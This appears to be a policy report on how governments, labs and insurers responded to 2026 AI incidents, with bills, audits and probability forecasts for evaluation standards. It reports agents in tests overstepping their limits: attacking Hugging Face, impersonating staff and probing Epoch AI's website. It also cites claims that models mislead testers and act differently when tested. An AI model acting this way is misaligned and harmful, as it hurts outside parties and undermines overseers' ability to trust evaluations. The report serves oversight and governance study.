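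The White House task force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of the software company Emergent. That may help with federal regulators, but it would probably not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, and so far California has posed the more immediate legal threat. A company might also use such a safe harbour to avoid paying for damage it could easily have prevented. Protecting the report itself while leaving the company liable for the harm would reduce that problem.

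### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, and cited the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models if the secretary of homeland security ordered it. Developers would also have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control.

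But the reporting duty excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", as DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The Hugging Face breach happened during a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it, even though the bill used the breach as an example. The draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Like SBOMs after SolarWinds, the bill was an existing proposal that fitted the incident poorly.

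Three larger proposals had followed by early December. The AI policy publication Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

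The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This resembles the chip-card rule, which made shops pay for fraud they could have prevented. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to consider, before turning off its safeguards, that it might have to pay for Hugging Face's losses. But the card rule worked partly because shops could buy a terminal that solved the problem, and no single product yet keeps capable agents contained. A rule that required approval only at release would not by itself have prevented a breach by a model that OpenAI was still testing.

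### Which responses are in use

These scores use the same scale as those for the security standards. Bills and recommendations are scored as if a legislature had passed them as written.

| Response | Tooling | Owner | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's conditions for risky tests | Partly | Yes | No | In use at AISI |
| Anthropic's internet shutoff for internal tests | Yes | Yes | No | In use, meant to be temporary |
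| OpenAI's tighter test controls | Partly | Yes | No | Partly in use |
| METR's investigation and embedded assessors | Partly | Partly | No | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Federal tests of hacking ability | Partly | No | No | Published |
| Ten federal practices | Partly | No | No | Published |
| White House disclosure demand | No | Yes | No | Announced, process not yet public |
| GovAI's recommendations | Partly | Yes | Partly | Published |
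| AI Kill Switch Act, reporting duty | No | Yes | ? | Bill |
| MONITOR Act, approval before release | Partly | Yes | Yes | Bill |

Some of these scores are generous. OpenAI gets a "yes" for owner because it has taken responsibility for its plan, though no outside rule requires this. The embedded assessors get a "partly" because the developer and the assessor share the work, and neither has a legal duty to find a problem. The White House could perhaps punish a silent developer by withdrawing contracts or cooperation, but it has not published a specific penalty. GovAI's recommendations would change existing laws, so they would have the same clear owners and untested fines as those laws.

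No outside body enforces any of the responses now in use. The testers acted quickly anyway because containment protects the organisation that pays for it. An agent that attacks strangers can embarrass a developer, expose it to lawsuits and ruin the test result. Federal agencies installed endpoint monitoring for similar reasons. Companies have less incentive to report incidents, since reporting mostly benefits other companies and the one that reports bears most of the legal risk.

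Self-interest may also weaken as the incidents fade from memory. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do always has a reason to turn off its filters, as AISI and OpenAI did for their July tests, or to give it internet access, as AISI did. The federal practices could help testers resist doing this, but the agencies can only "strongly encourage" organisations to follow them.

Some information still comes out voluntarily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is a running page with entries for July, August and September. OpenAI says there that it first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and later understood that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A reporting form that covered only the stolen passwords and software flaws would have left out this behavior.

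### The October events at Epoch AI

*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the group's website and impersonated staff. The agents did not get any private data. The events happened during an outside evaluation of models' behaviour that involved the company Trajectory Labs, so they provide an early check on whether outside evaluators had changed their practice.

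By October, any evaluator that followed the news had reason to expect this kind of incident. AISI's August 4 report had described agents using fake identities against real people and recommended that other testers limit internet access and use live monitoring. Yet agents in an outside evaluation could still reach a real organisation's website, and did so three times. The ten federal practices came out in mid-October, so they may have arrived too late to make a difference.

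This is only one evaluation, and it can't show how many others had become safer, because evaluators that contain their agents produce no incidents to count. Trajectory Labs may also have had some safeguards that limited the damage. But the case suggests that nearly three months after the Hugging Face breach, published advice had not reached or persuaded every outside tester. AISI needed about two months and the help of a national cybersecurity agency to tighten its own tests, and smaller evaluators may take longer.

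## Forecasts for AI evaluation and documentation standards

Most of the responses to the 2026 incidents are too new to judge, but the fifteen security standards give a rough starting point for forecasting whether they will last. A simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a standard will last as (comparable standards that lasted + 1) / (comparable standards + 2). If the only comparable standard lasted, the rule gives 67% instead of 100%, and with no comparable standards it gives 50%.

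Eleven of the fifteen standards lasted, so the rule gives 12/17, or 71%, for the next one. That is probably too high, because standards that fail quietly leave fewer records. A forecaster can improve this estimate by using only the cases that resemble the proposed standard and then adjusting for any remaining differences.

### A worked example

Several testers have begun to run dangerous models in secured environments and to monitor them more closely. Forecasting whether this will last takes four steps:

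1. Define success. On December 31, 2028, at least three of the six companies that signed the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have a published rule in force for tests of dangerous abilities. The rule closes off the open internet by default and requires complete logs for a stated period. A published report by an outside assessor confirms that at least two of the companies follow it.
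2. Choose similar cases. Five mandates in the table made organisations secure and monitor their own systems: PCI DSS, the two sets of pipeline rules, endpoint monitoring and agency logging.
3. Calculate the starting rate. PCI DSS, the 2022 pipeline rules and endpoint monitoring lasted. The 2021 pipeline list did not, and the government replaced the logging rules, which counts as a failure. The rate is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%.
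4. Adjust for named differences.

| Difference | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | | 57% |
| Containment protects the company that pays for it | +10 | 67% |
| Few companies have to act, and some have started | +10 | 77% |
| No outside party can enforce the rule | −10 | 67% |
| Complete logs are hard to keep | −5 | 62% |

The second adjustment has some recent support. In December 2026 the six companies agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). OpenAI had already said in October that it no longer trained its frontier models on the live internet (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The last adjustment reflects the federal agencies' trouble with logging after SolarWinds.

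The total rounds to 60%, but five cases are too few to give much confidence in it. Counting the logging rules as a success would raise the starting rate to 71%, while leaving out PCI DSS would lower it to 50%. Even if the five cases were a fair random sample, the 90% range for the true success rate would be about 27% to 85%, assuming, as Laplace's rule does, that every rate was equally likely at the start. The adjustments are judgements, and another careful forecaster could reach 45% or 75%.

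The starting rate also applies only to adopted standards, since the table contains no others. For a bill, a forecaster must first estimate its chance of becoming law. A bill with a 40% chance of passing and a 70% chance of lasting once passed has a 28% chance of doing both.

### Are AI developers like certificate authorities?

Certificate Transparency spread quickly partly because fairly few certificate authorities had to act. Frontier AI development is concentrated in even fewer companies. If the six accord companies secured their tests, many of the riskiest tests in the United States would become safer without any changes by the companies' customers. These companies also have far more money and engineers than most certificate authorities did.

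But AI has no equivalent of the browser yet. Developers offer their models directly to customers, so no intermediary has Chrome's power to refuse.

Test results are also harder to trust than signatures, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

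The comparison is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A browser maker can quickly stop trusting a certificate authority, but a developer can't recall a model from thousands of private computers. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Rules for a few large developers would not cover anyone who released such a worm.

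Some parts of AI testing do resemble certificates, however. A machine can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether a log exists and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the test measures the right thing. The certificate case is therefore better evidence for secured environments and retained logs than for standard evaluation scores.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

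The European Union has the clearest formal power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026 and seem to be untested. They cover models on the European market, so they would have done little about an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face breach. A developer unwilling to meet the EU's conditions could also launch elsewhere first, whereas a website that Chrome blocked lost Chrome users worldwide.

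The American government has shown it can act faster. On June 12, 2026, it used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But an order about two models doesn't give other developers a rule to follow. Chrome, by contrast, announced its requirements months or years ahead, which gave certificate authorities time to build the required systems.

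Government buyers could be more predictable if they put test requirements into contracts. Agencies had that chance with the attestation forms but apparently never used one to reject a product. Secrecy could also be an obstacle, because a hospital or state government can't use results it can't see or judge tests whose rules are secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share its framework for vetting models only with selected companies.

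Even if Congress required federal testing of AI models before release, a staff shortage could weaken the requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release under the proposal. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, so an understaffed CAISI would let models through untested.

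Cloud providers are in a better technical position because developers run many of their tests on rented machines, so a provider could intervene long before a model's release. But Google is both a cloud provider and a developer, and any provider that refused a large AI company would lose a very valuable customer. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign the accord. Cloud providers may have more influence through default settings. A provider that sold a test environment with internet access off and logging on by default would make safe testing easy, much as OpenSSL made downgrade protection easy.

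App stores are the least promising candidate. Apple and Google can reject an app, but customers can reach the same model through a website, and companies usually connect their software to it directly. Models in internal testing aren't distributed through app stores at all.

### AI insurance

Insurers could become gatekeepers by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. They would then need audit reports and test results to do their own work, unlike the attestation forms, which nobody needed. Insurers took on a similar role in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new dangers of electricity (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026).

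Much of the risk now falls under what insurers call silent coverage. An ordinary cyber or liability policy may neither mention AI nor exclude it, so the insurer could have to pay for harm it never priced. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

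Many insurers are responding by withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer said a growing number of insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. One of the exclusions removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI.

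The law firm Fenwick warns that exclusions in different insurance policies can leave some losses uncovered. Suppose an AI agent at a delivery company cancels hundreds of medicine shipments by mistake. The cyber policy might not pay because nobody broke in, and the liability policy might not pay because an AI made the mistake. The company now has a reason to be careful, but nobody has told it or the model's developer which safeguard would restore coverage.

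Trout and colleagues want insurers to use audits and performance tests when setting prices, and to encourage or require a forensic report before settling a major claim. They think insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Their lead author works for a company that insures AI risks and would benefit from this market growing, but they openly discuss the obstacles. Three suppliers provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an insurer covers 1,000 businesses and 300 of them use the same model, one defect could bring 300 claims at once, whereas fires usually happen one at a time.

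AI changes too quickly for insurers to rely on past losses. The largest developers may be able to bear many losses themselves, and covering the worst disasters would probably require a government guarantee or a special fund. By 2028, insurers are more likely to influence the companies that use AI agents than the ones that build them.

### Ten forecasts

These forecasts use the same approach as the worked example, with one change for proposals that nobody has adopted yet. For those proposals, the chance of adoption matters most. "The six" refers to the accord companies. Each forecast runs to December 31 of the year in the table.

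| Forecast | Year | Chance | What counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secured tests with retained logs | 2028 | 60% | The definition in the worked example |
| 2. Federal reporting duty | 2028 | 25% | A US law or regulation in force makes AI developers report AI incidents to a federal agency, with a penalty for failure |
| 3. Near-miss reporting in law | 2028 | 35% | A US federal, US state or EU law has passed that makes AI developers report near-misses in general |
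| 4. Shared severity scale | 2028 | 40% | A government or standards body has published a scale for AI incidents, and at least two of the six use it in public reports |
| 5. Required independent investigation | 2028 | 15% | A US, British or EU law in force requires someone independent of the developer to investigate a serious AI incident |
| 6. Incident section in system cards | 2027 | 45% | At least three of the six have a separate section in their latest card on incidents in training, testing and internal use |
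| 7. Published accord audits | 2027 | 40% | At least three of the six have published their auditor's findings, in full or in summary |
| 8. Audit that leads to action | 2028 | 40% | A developer, auditor or regulator publicly says that an outside audit begun after 2026 caused a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, or to stop a kind of test |
| 9. AI bills of materials | 2028 | 20% | At least two of the six supply one for their leading model that contains everything in the G7's minimum list |
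| 10. Government stops a release | 2028 | 40% | The US, UK or EU formally prevents or delays a model's first public release on safety grounds |

Some existing rules come close to meeting these definitions. CIRCIA would not count for the second forecast, because it covers computer attacks in general. California's reporting category for models that deceive their developers would not count for the third, since it covers only one kind of near-miss.

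### Reporting laws and severity scales

Congress has a poor record of passing AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the same week that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

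Conditions favour a law more than they did a year ago. Proposals are ready, as they were before the Exxon Valdez spill. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates from July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the sponsors had almost certainly started writing it before the admission. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists incident reporting, model cards and independent audits among the bill's requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then, and a Republican president will still have to sign it.

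Timing is the bigger problem, because a law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would have to pass by the end of June 2027 to be in force by the end of 2028. A 40% chance that Congress passes a reporting requirement and a 60% chance that it then takes effect in time give an overall chance of 24%, or about 25%.

A law requiring near-miss reporting has better odds because a single state could pass it, and the forecast requires only that it has passed. But lawmakers could leave reporting voluntary. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous database run by NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation safety. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so a voluntary database might collect more honest reports than a law would. If it succeeded, it would reduce the pressure for a compulsory system.

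The agencies behind the ten federal practices could publish a severity scale without action from Congress, and both insurers and analysts would find it useful. The main obstacle is agreeing on definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the phrase "critical safety incident" to CIRCIA, where officials still had no settled definition four years after the law passed.

### Audits and investigations

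The companies in the accord promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan points out that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also agreed to set up controls for "critical areas", but 凤凰网科技 reported that they and the government had not fully defined those areas. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor before anyone has agreed on what the auditor should examine, so the seventh forecast requires audit findings.

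State law will add pressure in 2028, when Illinois's annual audits begin. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, California must designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 1, 2028, and set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Oddly, the first audits in Illinois will take place before California has a register of qualified auditors.

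In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), urged the Senate to make audits compulsory and independent. Even without such a law, at least one audit is fairly likely to lead to action, because the definition requires only one case in two years and assessors already work inside OpenAI and Anthropic. A single case would not show that audits usually lead to action.

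Mandatory investigations are less likely. Companies can invite a friendly assessor without giving up control, whereas an investigator with legal powers could demand evidence that helps plaintiffs. Governments would also have to find people with the right skills, many of whom work for the companies under investigation.

Incident reporting would be easier to add to system cards, since a new section takes only a few pages and OpenAI already keeps a public list of incidents. The lawsuit in California makes this less likely, because a company's lawyers may prefer to put incidents on a separate page or leave them out until a court case ends.

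### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials for AI lists a system's software components along with parts such as models and training data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the first G7 guidance on what such a list should contain. Its minimum elements add to those for ordinary software. CISA updated the ordinary software elements in July, with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

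The working group wrote the guidance between August 2025 and February 2026, before the summer's incidents, and the guidance doesn't address what went wrong in them. For example, an accurate list of the parts in OpenAI's prototype would not have kept its agents off the internet.

The lists could be much more useful in a case like Log4j. Suppose researchers discover that someone has planted a hidden trigger in a popular open-weight model, so that a certain phrase makes it reveal private data. A bank with 60 AI products from outside suppliers could search complete lists for that model instead of asking every supplier.

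The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. Many developers also keep their training data secret, partly for commercial reasons. Smaller suppliers will probably adopt the lists first, because their customers can insist on them. There is therefore a 20% chance that two of the six companies supply complete lists by the end of 2028.

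### How another incident would change the odds

The worst incident of the next two years will matter to most of these forecasts. The three possibilities are:

- No worse incident than those of 2026.
- Harm to outsiders. An AI agent acts outside its limits and costs people or organisations outside the company at least $10 million, without meeting the next condition.
- Deaths or a failed essential service. Such an agent causes at least one death, or cuts off a service such as power, water or hospital care for a day or more for at least 10,000 people.

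The chances of these three possibilities are about 40%, 40% and 20% for the 2028 forecasts, and 60%, 30% and 10% for the two 2027 forecasts. Each forecast counts incidents up to June 30 of its year, so that people have six months to respond.

| Forecast | No worse incident | Harm to outsiders | Deaths or failed service | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secured tests | 55% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
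| 2. Federal reporting duty | 15% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| 3. Near-miss law | 25% | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| 4. Severity scale | 35% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 5. Required investigation | 10% | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 6. Incident section | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| 7. Published accord audits | 35% | 45% | 55% | 40% |
| 8. Audit leads to action | 35% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 9. AI bills of materials | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
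| 10. Government stops a release | 30% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The overall figure is the average of the other three, weighted by how likely each condition is. For the federal duty, that is 0.4 × 15% + 0.4 × 25% + 0.2 × 45%, or 25%.

A fatal incident would most raise the odds of a federal reporting duty, required investigations and government action against a release, because these need political support that officials do not yet have. It would not change the forecast for bills of materials, which address a different problem. Even after deaths, the probability of a federal reporting duty stays below 50%, because Nohrstedt and colleagues found almost no link between disasters and reform, and because Congress might pass a law that agencies could not put into force by the end of 2028.

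A disaster could also produce a hasty rule that does not last, like TSA's first pipeline list. The third column therefore shows a better chance that a rule will be adopted, but not necessarily that it will last.

These conditional figures are the least reliable of all, and no record of similar cases exists to check them against. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes conditional questions as one of the unsolved problems for AI forecasters, even though these systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

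### Comparison with published forecasts

Published forecasts cover government action in general better than they cover documentation. None seem to address a severity scale, incident sections or AI bills of materials.

| Question | Chance | When forecasters answered |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive US federal AI law before 2026 | 1% | Before the end of 2025 |
| US law, regulation or order requiring AI safety checks before January 20, 2029 | 35% | September 2025 |
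| US law or order with at least one new AI safety requirement in 2026 | 26% | May 2026 |
| US, UK or EU restricts a model's first public release by 2028 | 25% | May–June 2026 |

The first figure comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, and the forecasters were right that no such law would pass. The second comes from a related question on Metaculus, *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), and the third from Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Both of those questions count executive orders and many kinds of requirement. The second forecast here covers only a reporting duty already in force, so its 25% is more optimistic than it looks beside their 35% and 26%. The reasons for that optimism are the incidents since July and the coming change in Congress.

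The last figure is from a panel of AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who gave a 50% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Some thought companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary. The survey closed on June 10, two days before the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models and about a month before the Hugging Face breach. The June order did not meet the panel's definition, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it showed that the government was willing to intervene. Hashim and colleagues go further, describing approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach. Those events justify a figure above 25%, but the estimate stays at 40% because officials can often get a delay by asking privately, which would not count.

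For the third condition, the same panel of experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. A 20% chance by mid-2028 is plausible in comparison, since one death or a day without power is a much lower threshold. But the panel also counted military systems and deliberate misuse, so the two figures measure different risks.

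All of these numbers depend on politics, which is hard to forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions for 2026 and finds that most of the technical ones held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not.

### Early signs of paperwork

A standard can start turning into paperwork long before anyone withdraws it. Most of the warning signs should be visible in 2027 and 2028.

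| What to check | When | Worrying sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accord auditors | From January 2027 | Companies name an auditor but give no scope or completion date |
| California's first summary of incident reports | 2027 | It counts incidents without giving causes or repairs |
| System cards | Each major release | Incident sections repeat the same text, and no release decision refers to them |
| New York's oversight office | End of 2027 | Developers file reports, but the office has too few staff to question them |
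| Illinois audits | End of 2028 | Every developer passes, and none reports changing anything |
| AI bills of materials | End of 2028 | Suppliers produce them, but buyers can't name a case in which they searched one |

If every AI developer passed its audits, that would be a good reason to doubt the audits, since companies such as Heartland and Target passed card security assessments and still had data stolen. A useful audit should sometimes lead to a failure, a delay or an expensive repair, at least in its first years.

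Exceptions can show the same problem earlier. A tester may have a good reason to allow internet access for one experiment, as AISI thought it did in July 2026. But if a company grants such exceptions for most of its dangerous tests, its rule no longer describes what it does, even though an auditor would find every exception properly signed. Companies could make this visible by publishing how many exceptions they granted and refused.
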